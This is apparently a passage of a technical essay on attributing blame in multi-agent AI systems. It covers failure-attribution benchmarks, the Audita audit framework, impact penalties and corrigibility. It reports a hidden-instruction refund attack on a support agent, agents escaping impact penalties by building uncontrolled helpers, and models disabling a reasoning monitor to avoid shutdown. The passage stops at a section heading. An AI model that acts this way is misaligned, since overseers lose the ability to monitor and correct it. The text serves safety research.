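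Higher scores do not solve the problem of asking for a single culprit. If two helpers each issue a command that would wipe the database by itself, correcting only one command does not save the data, so neither helper made a decisive mistake as the benchmark defines it. In *DCFA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose that when no single correction would prevent the failure, the decisive error is the one whose correction would reduce the failure most. In the database example, neither correction alone would reduce it at all, so this rule does not identify a decisive error either. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead introduces a benchmark of 289 runs in which experts may attribute the same failure in several ways.

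*Who&When Pro*, a larger successor to the 2025 benchmark, has 12,326 failed runs. It replays a successful run up to some point and then injects an error, so the original run shows that the task succeeded without it. DeFA found the right step in 80.3% of 300 text runs from this set. These runs suit a test that looks for a single culprit better than many real failures do, because each has one injected error.

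BLADE comes closer to judging conduct because it checks, at selected handoffs, whether the receiving agent used its source faithfully and within the requirements of the task. These checks are meant to distinguish an agent that repeats a wrong figure it received from one that misreads a correct figure, even if both pass on the same error. In four sets of runs, adding the checks to a map of the dependencies between steps improved step accuracy by 2.4–3.4 percentage points.

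### Rerunning a step

These programs estimate from the log what a correction would have changed. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tests this by running the agent again. The program returns to a step, keeps everything before it, has the same model choose its action again, and continues the run to the end. It repeats this many times and compares how often the bad outcome occurs with what happened in the original run.

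Shah's main example is a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. Suppose the agent follows such an instruction 60% of the time (an invented figure).

| Step chosen afresh | Reruns that end in a refund | Change from the original run |
|---|---|---|
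| Looking up the order | 60% | 40 points lower |
| Deciding to refund | 60% | 40 points lower |
| Calling the refund tool | 100% | None |
| Writing the confirmation | 100% | None |

Looking up the order appears to matter as much as the decision, because rerunning from that step also repeats the decision. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which choosing again still makes a statistically clear difference, and calls it the point of commitment. Here, that step is the decision to refund.

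Rerunning a step can identify a cause only if the agent might have chosen differently. If the agent followed the hidden instruction every time, rerunning any step would change nothing, and the program would find no cause even though the failure was completely predictable. Shah's program can also force another action, replace a tool's result, edit the message history or swap the model. Deleting the hidden instruction from the history would expose the problem, but someone has to think of making that change.

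Unlike Triantafyllou and colleagues, Shah does not hold the chance events of the original run fixed, so the result describes how similar runs tend to end rather than what would have happened in that run. Shah checked the method on small artificial models with known answers. In one, the failure required two bad steps, and a version of the method based on Shapley values assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, close to the correct 0.455 each. The demonstrations use mock tools because rerunning an agent with real ones could issue real refunds.

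### From a signed record to a causal grade

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) combines reruns with the Chockler-Halpern score. It considers fleets of robots that take orders from AI systems. After an accident, the robot's maker, the software supplier, the factory's operator and its insurer all have reasons to blame one another. An ordinary debugging log does not settle the dispute because it does not establish who wrote an entry, when they wrote it, or whether entries are missing.

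In Audita, each agent signs its messages with a cryptographic key. In each message, the agent lists the earlier messages it is acting on and states the effect it commits to producing. At regular intervals, the recorder publishes a digital fingerprint of the latest messages, so anyone who holds the fingerprint can detect later changes to them. The operator declares which outcome to explain, such as a robot coming within half a metre of a person or a batch of goods failing its test.

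In one of Du and Chen's examples, two planning agents each produce the same unsafe plan. A dispatcher bases an order on both plans, and a robot carries it out and causes harm. Either plan alone would have been enough to lead to the harm.

Audita first checks whether each message's effect arrived, meaning that it occurred and carried through to the harm. Both plans pass because the dispatcher's order cites both. If the order had cited only the first plan, the second would have failed this check and received a grade of 0. The check has the same role as the variable for whether Billy's rock hits the bottle, except that the modeller chose whether to include that variable, while here the information comes from the signed record.

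The program then grades the remaining messages under Halpern's 2015 definition, using the formula that Alechina and colleagues use for single events. Removing one plan does not prevent the harm but removing both does, so each planner gets 1/2. The dispatcher and the robot each get 1, because the harm depended on each of their acts. An agent gets the highest grade given to any of its messages, so it cannot lower its grade by splitting one order into several messages.

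Finally, Audita reruns the incident without the suspected cause. It reports the cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by at least a preset margin. This catches errors in the causal model, since removing a cause that exists only in the model's equations will not lower the risk by that much.

The resulting grades are odd, however, because the dispatcher and the robot only passed the plan along but have twice the grade of the planners that produced it. Audita labels agents that faithfully relay what they receive as conduits, but this label is separate from the grade.

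### Duty, breach, causation and harm

To say more about conduct, Du and Chen borrow the structure of a negligence claim. For each agent, the program makes four findings:

- **Duty:** which declared rules applied to the agent at the time.
- **Breach:** which of its messages, or failures to send a required message, broke those rules.
- **Causation:** its grade, with the reruns that confirm it.
- **Harm:** the declared outcome and how severe it was.

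An agent is culpable only if it broke a duty and has a grade above 0. The following incidents come from CulpaBench, a benchmark that Du and Chen built to test Audita.

| Incident | Agent | Grade | Broke a duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent in a chain garbles an order and the rest relay it | The agent that garbled it | 1 | Yes |
| | Every other agent in the chain | 1 | No |
| A supervisor does not send a required halt, and a robot hits someone | The supervisor | 1 | Yes |
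| | The agent that ordered the movement | 1 | No |
| A halt stops a dangerous order, and a later order causes harm | The author of the stopped order | 0 | Yes |
| | The author of the later order | 1 | No |

In the chain, only the finding of breach, not the grades, distinguishes the agent that made the mistake from those that passed it on. The same is true of the supervisor, whose failure to act is a cause because the model has a variable for each required message that nobody sent. In the last incident nobody is culpable, because the agent that caused the harm was not the one that broke a duty.

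A duty has to be a rule that a program can check from the agent's own signed messages and the messages it received. The question of whether an employee was serving the employer's purposes is hard to write as such a rule. Du and Chen present the verdict as evidence for courts, insurers and regulators, and say it does not divide legal liability.

### Results on arithmetic problems

Du and Chen tested Audita on a team of language models that solved school arithmetic problems. A planner set out the work, three solvers produced answers, an aggregator combined them and a verifier checked the result. Each solver's answer had to match its working, and the aggregator had to follow a declared rule for combining answers. Du and Chen injected faults and ran three sets of 480 problems.

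They measured responsibility error, the total difference between the grades a method reports and the correct ones, so lower is better.

| Method | Responsibility error |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 0.589 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita, causation only | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| Audita with duties, correct answers available | 0.170 |
| Audita with duties, no correct answers | 0.159 |

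Audita did better than a method that changes one step at a time, but only when it checked duties. Shapley values came fairly close to the full system, and with a smaller language model they did better than Audita (0.041 against 0.111). The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, so the comparison may make Audita look better than it is.

Almost every failure in Du and Chen's tests had two causes, a solver that made a mistake and an aggregator that did not do its duty. They had expected very few failures with joint causes because they had injected single faults. They put the share at 95–98%, though their counts for the three sets (56 of 57, 43 of 47 and 39 of 41) give 98%, 91% and 95%. They see a similar pattern in Who&When. In 58.7% of its logs, an agent assigned to verify or coordinate stayed silent during the decisive mistake, and the benchmark attributes the failure to a different agent.

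These findings depend partly on how Du and Chen defined a duty. An aggregator with a duty to prevent bad outcomes counts as a cause of nearly all of them. If Du and Chen had given the verifier a similar duty, more failures would probably have had three causes.

### Who decided the correct grades?

Du and Chen calculated the error by comparing each agent's grade with a reference grade, which they derived from the Chockler-Halpern definition and the duties they had declared. Audita uses the same definition and duties, whereas a method that ignores duties is bound to get some grades wrong. The fall in error from 0.408 to 0.159 therefore shows that Audita can apply its own definition to messy conversations between language models, but not that the definition assigns responsibility well, since no court, engineer or group of volunteers judged the incidents.

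The two best scores in the table illustrate this. When a solver reasons consistently and fulfills every duty but still gets the answer wrong, only the version of Audita with the correct answers records a breach. The target counts such a solver as innocent, so the version without the answers scored slightly better. If the target had counted wrong answers as blameworthy, the ranking might have been reversed. The gap of 0.011 is also smaller than the variation between the three sets.

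On CulpaBench, Audita's error was 0.000 for every type of incident. Du and Chen calculated the correct grades with a separate program and reran a simulated factory to find out what would have happened otherwise. The perfect score is good evidence that the software has no serious bugs, but both programs implement the same definitions, so it doesn't test whether those definitions are right.

CulpaBench also provides little evidence of how often fractional grades would matter. Its incidents draw on 42 public records of robot accidents. In every record with several failures, each failure was necessary for the accident, so each would get a grade of 1. Du and Chen took the case of two sufficient causes, where each gets 1/2, from legal and philosophical writing.

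Some of the results depend less on the definitions. In 300 simulated accidents caused by outside events, with no agent involved, Audita assigned no blame, while language-model judges named a culprit every time, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. In another test, repairs guided by Audita's verdict prevented 2.4 times as much physical harm as the same number of random repairs. Random repair is a weak baseline, but the amount of harm prevented does not depend on how responsibility is defined.

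Audita did not have this advantage on Who&When because it could not rerun the dataset's old logs. A reduced version that only read the logs identified the right agent in 40.8% of them and the right step in 32.1%. The same language model, used as a judge in three ways, scored 41–51% for agents and 26–34% for steps.

### Changing only the duties

Du and Chen also kept the causal facts of their incidents the same and changed only the duties. The grades stayed the same, but the verdict on culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases. They conclude that every verdict must be reported with the duty standard it relies on.

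For example, suppose the coordinating agent in the lost database case told its helpers to free up disk space without listing any data to keep, and both wiped the database. The coordinating agent's grade is still 1 and each helper's is still 1/2, whatever their duties were.

| Declared duty | Coordinating agent | Each helper |
|---|---|---|
| No agent may delete customer records | Involved, not culpable | Culpable |
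| Every instruction must list the data to keep | Culpable | Involved, not culpable |
| Both duties | Culpable | Culpable |

A coordinating agent that tells another agent to delete records does not break a ban on deleting records, because it deletes nothing itself. Moving the ban from the agent's objective into an audit does not fix this. Whoever writes the duties has to anticipate that an agent can cause a loss by instructing other agents. A company that wrote the duties for its own agents could also choose ones that they would rarely break.

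### Involved but not culpable

Du and Chen give another reason to separate causation from culpability. Team members can act in ways that make an innocent agent causally pivotal, so that the harm really does depend on what that agent did. Signatures don't prevent this, because every message is genuine. The innocent agent's grade rose to 1 in all 600 simulated incidents of this kind.

If a grade of 1 were enough for blame, an agent that had followed all its rules would be blamed in all 600 incidents. Audita instead reports that the agent was involved but broke no duty. In all 600, it also identified the participant that had created the situation. Du and Chen prove that an agent that complied with its declared duties cannot be found culpable, whatever the others do, because a finding of culpability requires a breach by that agent.

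Du and Chen prove that no rule based only on the record can both clear every agent that followed its duties and catch every agent whose wrong answer caused harm. An agent whose honest mistake caused harm belongs to both groups, so any rule must fail one of the two requirements. Du and Chen choose to clear the agent, as the law of negligence would.

A verdict that depends on an agent's own breach cannot establish vicarious liability. Audita could help establish that a helper breached a duty and caused a loss, but a separate rule would still be needed to hold the principal liable for it.

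### What the record must contain

Audita's guarantees depend on three assumptions. The first is that an investigator can rerun the agents exactly, which requires the same model weights, software and random seeds. Companies that offer models over the internet process many requests together, which can slightly change the arithmetic and therefore the output. For these models, Audita reruns the agents many times and reports a statistical estimate instead.

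Audita also assumes that all influence between agents passes through the recorded channel. When Du and Chen deliberately moved 31% of the coordination outside this channel, Audita could no longer attribute 15.7% of the responsibility to any agent. It did not shift this share onto innocent agents in any of 1,200 simulated incidents. The third assumption is that nobody steals an agent's signing key.

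Missing messages make the grades less precise. If someone deletes one of the two unsafe plans, an investigator can tell from the published fingerprints that a message is missing, but not whether the other planner was the only cause. Audita then reports that planner's grade as a range from 1/2 to 1. In 450 tests with deleted messages, the range always included the correct grade.

Exact calculation is practical only for small incidents. The calculation took 0.92 seconds with eight interacting messages and 62 seconds with fourteen, roughly doubling with each extra message. At that rate, thirty messages would take about a month and a half. All the tests were simulations, and the method does not cover harm that builds up gradually rather than occurring at a specific moment.

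Most current systems do not keep the records Audita needs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent A that delegates a task to an agent B. B uses a third-party add-on, which calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log records B's call to the service, but not that A started the task or that the system chose the add-on while running. An investigator can therefore see who carried out the last step but cannot trace it back to A.

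A causal model based on that log would have no variable for A's instruction, so A would have no grade and B would appear to have acted alone. Yao's test for a frolic could not be applied either, because it needs a chain from the user's objective to the harmful step. Nian and colleagues propose measuring the share of an agent system's actions for which the full chain survives, from the user through every agent and tool. They also measure the average number of links an investigator can recover.

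Logs also often omit retries, approvals and handoffs between agents, and one missing field can make a rule impossible to check. For example, if a log has no field for approvals, an auditor cannot use it to tell whether an agent obtained the approval it needed. Keeping better records seems to add little delay. In Nian and colleagues' tests, checking each action before it ran and adding it to a tamper-evident record caused a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds.

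## Impact penalties when the agent builds a helper

Researchers have tried to prevent harm by adding an impact penalty to an AI agent's objective, which reduces the agent's reward if it changes the world, or its own power over the world, too much. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong showed that an agent could escape several of these penalties by building a helper. His examples are robots on small grids, but they expose a fault in how designers define the objective, so his argument doesn't depend on any real system having behaved this way.

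### What to compare the world with

To penalize an agent's impact, a designer has to compare the actual world with some other one, called the baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent at each step a total reward of

task reward − β × d(s, s′),

where s is the actual state of the world, s′ is the baseline state, d measures the difference between them, and β sets how much the difference matters. With a suitable β, an agent walks around a vase in its path, because the detour costs little. It still breaks eggs to make an omelette, because it can't do the task otherwise.

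The simplest baseline is the environment's starting state. But an agent that loses reward for every departure from that state has a reason to stop people from changing things. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. An agent with this baseline takes the sushi off the belt, because the person would eat it and that change would be irreversible.

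Designers therefore often use a world in which the agent takes no action, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing, and let T(s, a) be the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s, with everyone else's behavior included in T. There are two common versions:

- **Inaction baseline.** The agent has done nothing since the start. The baseline state s′ₜ comes from applying T to the starting state t times, always with the action ∅.
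- **Stepwise inaction baseline.** The agent did nothing at the last step only, so s′ₜ = T(sₜ₋₁, ∅).

The inaction and stepwise baselines both work like a but-for test. The inaction baseline applies the test to everything the agent has done, while the stepwise baseline applies it only to the latest action.

Krakovna and colleagues prefer the stepwise baseline because the inaction baseline can make an agent undo its own good work. Suppose an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the inaction baseline penalizes the agent for as long as the vase is intact. The agent does best by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. The stepwise baseline penalizes each change only once, when the agent makes it, so the agent gains nothing by reversing it.

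### A helper that works while the agent does nothing

The actual state is sₜ = T(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), where aₜ₋₁ is the agent's last action. If that action was ∅, then sₜ and s′ₜ are the same state, and the stepwise penalty is zero whatever else is going on in the world. Armstrong draws the consequence in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* (2020). Once an agent has a helper, it can do nothing from then on while the helper pursues the task without restriction, provided that the helper never takes away the agent's ability to do nothing. (If chance plays a part in what happens, the penalty may not be exactly zero, but what remains also reflects luck.)

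Suppose the coordinating agent starts a helper at step 1 and then does nothing, and the helper wipes 1,000 customer records at step 3. The penalty here is the number of records lost beyond the baseline.

| Step | Coordinating agent | Helper | Records lost so far | Inaction penalty | Stepwise penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts the helper | Not yet active | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Does nothing | Looks for files | 0 | 0 | 0 |
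| 3 | Does nothing | Wipes the records | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 4 | Does nothing | Stops | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Starting the helper was a but-for cause of the loss. The stepwise penalty does not capture this because, by the time the records disappear, the only action it evaluates is doing nothing at step 3.

Researchers still use penalties of this form. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) takes its penalty from earlier work by Turner and colleagues:

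Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|.

Here Qᵢ is how well the agent could achieve auxiliary objective i after an action, and a₀ is the baseline action. If the agent takes a₀ itself, every term is zero.

Krakovna and colleagues had already found a related gap. If an agent puts a vase on a belt and the vase breaks two steps later, the stepwise baseline already includes the broken vase by then, so the agent isn't penalized for it. They fix this with inaction rollouts, which predict what will happen if the agent does nothing from now on. The designer compares the rollout after the agent's action with the rollout after ∅. In the database example, the coordinating agent would be penalized at step 1, because only the rollout with the helper includes the loss. If each step's weight is 0.9 times the previous step's, and the weights add up to 1, the penalty is 0.9² × 1,000 = 810.

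Armstrong's claim that a helper "completely undermines all impact measures" under the stepwise baseline is therefore too strong once designers add these rollouts. He accepts in the comments that the rollouts effectively turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that starts when the agent creates the helper. What the agent can still do without penalty then depends on what the penalty measures.

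### Penalties on abilities and penalties on changes

Armstrong calls a penalty "indexical" if it refers to the agent's own abilities, and "non-indexical" if it refers only to the state of the world. He applies the distinction to three proposals:

- **Twenty billion questions**, from an earlier paper of his, compares the expected values of a very large number of variables that describe the world. It is non-indexical, so a change costs the same whether the agent or its helper makes it.
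- **Relative reachability**, from Krakovna and colleagues, measures how much harder it has become for the agent to reach each possible state, averaged over all states. Only losses of ability count.
- **Attainable utility**, from Turner and colleagues, measures how far the agent's ability to achieve each of a set of auxiliary objectives has changed. Gains and losses both count.

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, a longer post by Armstrong, shows how an agent can avoid a penalty on gains by building a helper. A robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button. The only auxiliary objective is to reach a red button, which is eight moves away at the start. A reward k moves away is worth γᵏ, where γ is slightly below 1, so the robot's ability to reach the red button is worth γ⁸. Under the inaction baseline, the robot loses reward whenever it is fewer than eight moves from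 the red button. The short route to the blue button passes right by the red one, so the robot takes a 28-move corridor instead.

A helper can take the short route in nine moves. On the way, the helper comes within one move of the red button, but the penalty depends on what the robot could do, and the robot is still eight moves from the button. Building the helper therefore benefits the robot if construction takes fewer than 19 turns and does not itself trigger a penalty. For example, if γ is 0.95 and construction takes ten turns, the blue button is worth 0.38 to the robot with a helper and 0.24 without one.

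The robot can avoid a penalty during construction by programming the helper to stay idle until it sees that the robot is not heading for the red button. The robot's ability is calculated on the assumption that it does head there, in which case the helper never interferes. In reality the robot stands still, so the helper sets off.

The trick works only if the robot gives up some control over the helper. If the helper obeyed orders, the robot could get the red button pressed in one move by shouting "go south!", and the penalty would count that as one of the robot's abilities. The objective therefore rewards building a helper that ignores the robot's orders. American employment law holds employers liable for conduct subject to their control, and it would be odd to give an AI agent a reason to loosen its control over a helper.

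Penalties on losses of ability work better. Suppose the robot can build a working helper only by giving it the robot's own legs. The robot can then no longer reach the red button itself, and it is penalized for the loss unless the helper still obeys the robot. An obedient helper preserves the robot's ability, which is what the penalty was meant to protect. Armstrong's results for the three proposals are as follows.

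| Penalty | What it measures | Stepwise baseline without rollouts | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Changes in the world | Helper escapes it | Penalty holds |
| Relative reachability | Lost abilities | Helper escapes it | Penalty holds |
| Attainable utility | Gained and lost abilities | Helper escapes it | Helper mostly escapes it |

The result is worst for the attainable utility penalty, which was meant to stop an agent from becoming too powerful. Armstrong hasn't proved that an agent could always build a suitable helper. With many auxiliary objectives, the helper would have to satisfy many constraints at once. He argues only that a capable agent could probably build one, since he found ways to do it himself in simple cases.

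The penalty still offers some protection. If the helper is on its way to press the red button, the robot can achieve that objective just by waiting, so its measured ability rises and it is penalized. Attainable utility with the inaction baseline would likewise penalize an agent whose helper wipes a database, if deleting records were among the auxiliary objectives. But the designer would have to think of including that objective, and a general penalty was meant to avoid the need to list every possible harm.

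### Does the remedy need a definition of a helper?

An obvious repair is to add the helper's abilities to the agent's. Armstrong objects that a designer would first have to define a helper. If a robot sends a boulder rolling past the red button, it makes no sense to calculate what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south, yet a helper with a fixed program is just as bound to its path. In a comment on his earlier post, Armstrong calls the general definition of a subagent "a very tricky unsolved problem" and says he feels it is unsolvable.

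Another commenter replied that the designer needs to identify only the state just before the helper exists. One of the auxiliary objectives can then be to reach any other state. The rollout stays in the original state if the agent builds nothing but contains a different state if it builds a helper, so the agent is penalized for building one.

The proposal works on Armstrong's grid, where nothing moves unless a robot moves it. It fails in a world that changes by itself, because even a clock on the wall makes both rollouts leave the original state, and the objective can no longer distinguish them. Even on the grid, it penalizes moving a box in the same way as building a helper. Comparing every later state directly with the original one doesn't help either, because that is the starting-state baseline, which leads the agent to take away people's sushi.

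Armstrong also argues that it isn't enough for the agent to receive some penalty for building a helper. Designers want the agent to do useful work, so they will set β low enough to allow some impact. Building a helper might then incur a smaller penalty than any safe way of doing the job. The commenter agreed that this comparison matters and mentioned a case where helpers become more attractive. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, an agent driving along a winding road may be penalized for every turn of the wheel, because doing nothing at each bend would lead to a crash. If it builds a helper to do the driving, those repeated penalties stop.

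The commenter's remedy therefore fails as a general solution, and Armstrong's examples suggest that even a definition of a helper would not be enough. In one, which involves no helper, the robot disables its ability to turn while walking. It can then take the short route past the red button without being able to press it, so it incurs no penalty. This works because the penalty depends on what the agent could do later, which the agent can change by restricting itself. A penalty on changes in the world avoids this problem and needs no definition of a helper, at least with the inaction baseline. Its designers have to choose the variables well and accept that the agent may put the vase back on the belt.

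One commenter on Armstrong's longer post attributed the loophole to a failure to distinguish helpers from people, and compared the problem to deciding who is responsible when a couple's son breaks a vase. Another replied that responsibility is "a red herring in impact measurement". Penalties based on actual causation depend on the view that responsibility is relevant to measuring impact.

### Finding agents by experiment

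*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a candidate for the definition that Armstrong thought impossible. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions affected the world differently. In its example, a mouse stands between two squares, and the cheese is usually in the right one. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse can learn this, the mouse starts going left. A rock that happens to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

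To apply the definition, Kenton and colleagues pair each variable in a structural causal model with a second variable that represents the rule that sets its value. An experimenter changes one rule at a time and records which other rules change in response. An algorithm then uses these results to identify which variables are decisions and which outcomes the decisions serve. Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm identifies these correctly under certain assumptions, including that every agent maximizes expected utility.

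A rolling boulder does not adapt, and neither does a helper with a fixed program. Kenton and colleagues say the same of a thermostat, which would behave the same way if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler. The thermostat counts as an agent only together with the process that created it, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Similarly, the boulder and the robot that launched it form an agent if the robot would have aimed the boulder elsewhere had the buttons been elsewhere. This answers Armstrong's question about the boulder well, but it identifies the robot's own choice, not a second agent whose abilities a designer could add to the penalty.

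Helpers built on language models might count as agents in their own right, since they can read about a change and respond without retraining. But the algorithm merges agents that share a goal, which Kenton and colleagues regard as an error. Merging the coordinating agent with its helper would be useful for an impact penalty, but in their example the algorithm also merges a robot with the human it assists. A penalty built on the algorithm could therefore count the user's abilities as the agent's.

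What counts as a decision also depends on which variables the modeler includes. If the modeler leaves out a decision but includes its direct effects, the algorithm labels the effects as decisions. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) criticizes a similar view for making agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) argues that requiring an outside agent to draw the line between a system and its surroundings leads to an infinite regress. An engineer only needs somebody to draw the line, so the regress matters less to them than the dependence on variables, which also matters for causal scores.

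### Controlling which helpers an agent may build

Designers can also regulate the creation of helpers without tracing the helpers' effects. *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, lists requirements for a corrigible agent, meaning one that accepts correction. The agent should pursue its ordinary goal unless asked to shut down, in which case it should do so. It should neither prevent people from pressing its shutdown button nor cause them to press it. Any agents it creates should also be corrigible.

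Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a way to convert almost any goal into one that meets these requirements. For each action, the agent also chooses whether to accept or refuse changes to its goal that people send through an approved channel. Refusing is free, so the agent has no reason to spend effort on blocking the channel. Its reward is then

Q(s, a, refusing changes) + δ if it accepts changes,

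where Q is the value that the original goal assigns to the action when the agent refuses changes, and δ is a small bonus. The agent gets the same Q whether it accepts or refuses. It therefore chooses the same action as before, and accepts changes for the sake of the bonus. It receives the reward as soon as it chooses and takes no account of later rewards, so it has no reason to protect its goal.

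Hudson tested the idea on language models doing a coding task. A monitor could read the models' reasoning, and they faced shutdown if it caught them planning to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of cases. The rate was 1% when the prompt gave them the transformed goal.

To cover helpers, Hudson also lets the agent refuse changes to its descendants' goals without any loss, then applies the transformation to a goal with an added penalty. The penalty applies to any action in A_NRC, the set of actions that create agents without the required property. It is larger than the gap between the best and worst values the original goal can assign, so no benefit can outweigh it. Hudson proves that the resulting goal gives the agent no reason to create such helpers, and that the same holds for the helpers' own helpers. The experiments do not test this part.

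The proof assumes that somebody already knows which actions belong in A_NRC. Hudson says that a full definition of the actions that create agents is beyond the paper's scope, so Armstrong's problem recurs in defining this set. Hudson suggests using actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal as a short-term approximation. This would miss a coordinating agent that starts a helper by sending instructions to an existing model, which involves no training. The company that runs the system could add to the set its own command for starting helpers, but the agent might instead write a script that calls another company's model.

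Sorting helpers into safe and unsafe ones is also hard in principle. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no program can decide, for every agent that an attacker might have modified, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. The same limit would apply to a program that judges arbitrary new helpers. Nayebi also shows that the check is feasible over a limited number of steps, so a designer could permit only helpers that pass it for a fixed period.

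Even a perfect rule of this kind would not measure the losses that helpers cause. A helper that accepts every request to shut down can still wipe a database before anyone sends one. Hudson acknowledges that serious damage may come before a correction, and suggests combining corrigibility with incentives for caution, citing work by Turner and colleagues as an example. Nayebi combines them in an agent that ranks obedience to its overseers above low impact, and low impact above its task. Its low-impact objective is a version of the attainable utility penalty, which fared worst in Armstrong's analysis.

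## Putting responsibility for helpers into an AI's objective

Designers could penalize an agent for the harms it causes rather than for its impact, using a causal definition to decide which harms those are. *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (Herlau, 2022) trains an agent this way. The agent in the experiment has no helpers, but someone else will certainly do the same harm if it doesn't, a situation that an ordinary objective handles badly.

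### The camper and the pyromaniac

Albert wants to camp in a dry forest. A safe site is worth 10 to him. An unsafe site is easier to reach and worth 20, but a campfire there burns the forest down, which costs 100. A pyromaniac will burn the forest down sooner or later, whatever Albert does. Safe camping therefore brings a total of 10 − 100 = −90, and unsafe camping 20 − 100 = −80. An agent that maximizes this total learns to camp at the unsafe site and start the fire itself.

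Herlau keeps the camping rewards and changes only the penalty for the fire. The method needs a structural causal model, which Herlau writes by hand. Its main variables are Albert's choice of site, whether the pyromaniac starts a fire, and whether the forest burns. Herlau specifies which events in the simulation determine each variable's value. When the forest burns, the program finds all the actual causes of the fire under the original Halpern-Pearl definition. Unsafe camping is a cause even if the pyromaniac would have started a fire later, because the fire depends on the camping in the contingency where he does nothing.

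The program then estimates how far the agent is to blame for each cause. Comparing probabilities would not work here. A run ends when the forest burns, so an agent that burns it first seems to have prevented the pyromaniac's fire. Herlau measures time instead. Let T be the expected number of steps until the cause occurs, given the agent's action, and let T⁺ be the longest the agent could have delayed it. Then

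blame = 1 − T / T⁺.

An action that moves a cause from 100 steps away to 1 step away has a blame of 0.99. The program stores how long a delay was possible earlier, so an agent can't escape blame for a catastrophic action by behaving well afterwards. The blame disappears only if the agent returns to a state where the cause is far away again.

The penalty for the fire is 100 times the largest blame assigned to any of its causes. Herlau compared this method with Q-learning, a standard way to learn the value of each action by trial and error.

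| | Ordinary Q-learning | Herlau's method |
|---|---|---|
| Site the agent learned to choose | Unsafe | Safe |
| Average total, if its actions always worked | −80.000 | −90.008 |
| Average total, if they worked 70% of the time | −82.286 | −90.640 |

Herlau's text describes the percentage as the chance that an action has no effect, but this matches the totals only if it is the chance that the action does have an effect. The totals use the original rewards, so the second agent gave up about 10 points to avoid starting the fire. Its estimated blame was 0.989 for its own unsafe campfire and 0.002 for the pyromaniac's fire. With the new penalty, safe camping is worth 10 − 0.2 = 9.8 and unsafe camping is worth 20 − 98.9 = −78.9.

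The agent learned these estimates by burning down a simulated forest many times. Nobody could train an agent this way on a customer's database, because the agent would damage real data while learning.

### From the pyromaniac to a helper

Herlau's penalty depends on the largest blame among all the causes of the harm, including other people's acts. The pyromaniac's fire adds almost nothing to the penalty only because Albert can't hasten it. In the simulation, the pyromaniac has a 10% chance of starting a fire at each step, so his fire is about ten steps away. If Albert could reduce that to two steps by handing him matches, the blame would be 1 − 2/10 = 0.8, and the penalty would be 80.

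A helper's act would count in the same way. Suppose a coordinating agent's instruction leads a helper to wipe a database two steps later, and without it the helper would have taken 200 steps to do so. The blame is 1 − 2/200 = 0.99. Doing nothing while the helper works lets the agent escape a stepwise impact penalty, but it doesn't reduce this blame, because the program stores the earlier delay. Failing to stop a helper can count too. If the agent had a cancel command that would have delayed the wipe for 200 steps, T⁺ is 200 whether or not the agent gave the instruction.

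Herlau did not test any of this. The pyromaniac takes no instructions, and the causal model has a fixed set of variables, so a designer who writes the model in advance would have to include the acts of helpers the agent has not yet created.

In *Did I Do That?*, Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente (2021) had already used blame in training, but to reward agents for discovering what they can control. They explain that doing nothing is a poor standard of comparison because it would clear an agent of blame for standing still beside a bomb and getting hurt. They instead compare each action's effect with the average effect of all the available actions. Herlau's comparison with the longest possible delay is stricter, and it suits a coordinating agent that could have called off its helper.

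### Tracing causation or adding up acts

Designers could hold an agent responsible for its helpers in two ways. They could trace causation from the agent's instruction to the loss and penalize the agent according to the instruction's degree of responsibility. Or they could count the helpers' acts as the agent's own, which is the formal counterpart of vicarious liability.

The next table applies both methods to the lost database, using Chockler and Halpern's score. For the adding method, the instruction and the acts of all the agent's helpers form a single variable. The scores are new calculations, not published results.

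| Version of the case | Tracing | Adding |
|---|---|---|
| Both helpers act only when told | 1 | 1 |
| The second helper would have acted anyway | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both helpers would have acted anyway | 0 | 1 |
| The first helper acts when told, and a stranger's program would have wiped the data anyway | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the second version, adding gives 1 because the second helper's act now belongs to the coordinating agent, and no other agent's act has to change.

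A weakness of tracing is that an agent can lower its score by working alongside helpers that are likely to do the harm anyway. Adding keeps the score at 1 however many such helpers there are.

The second and fourth versions have the same equations. They differ only in whether the second actor works for the coordinating agent, and this difference alone changes the score under adding from 1 to 1/2. Adding therefore requires a rule from outside the causal model that specifies whose acts to include.

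### Whose acts to add

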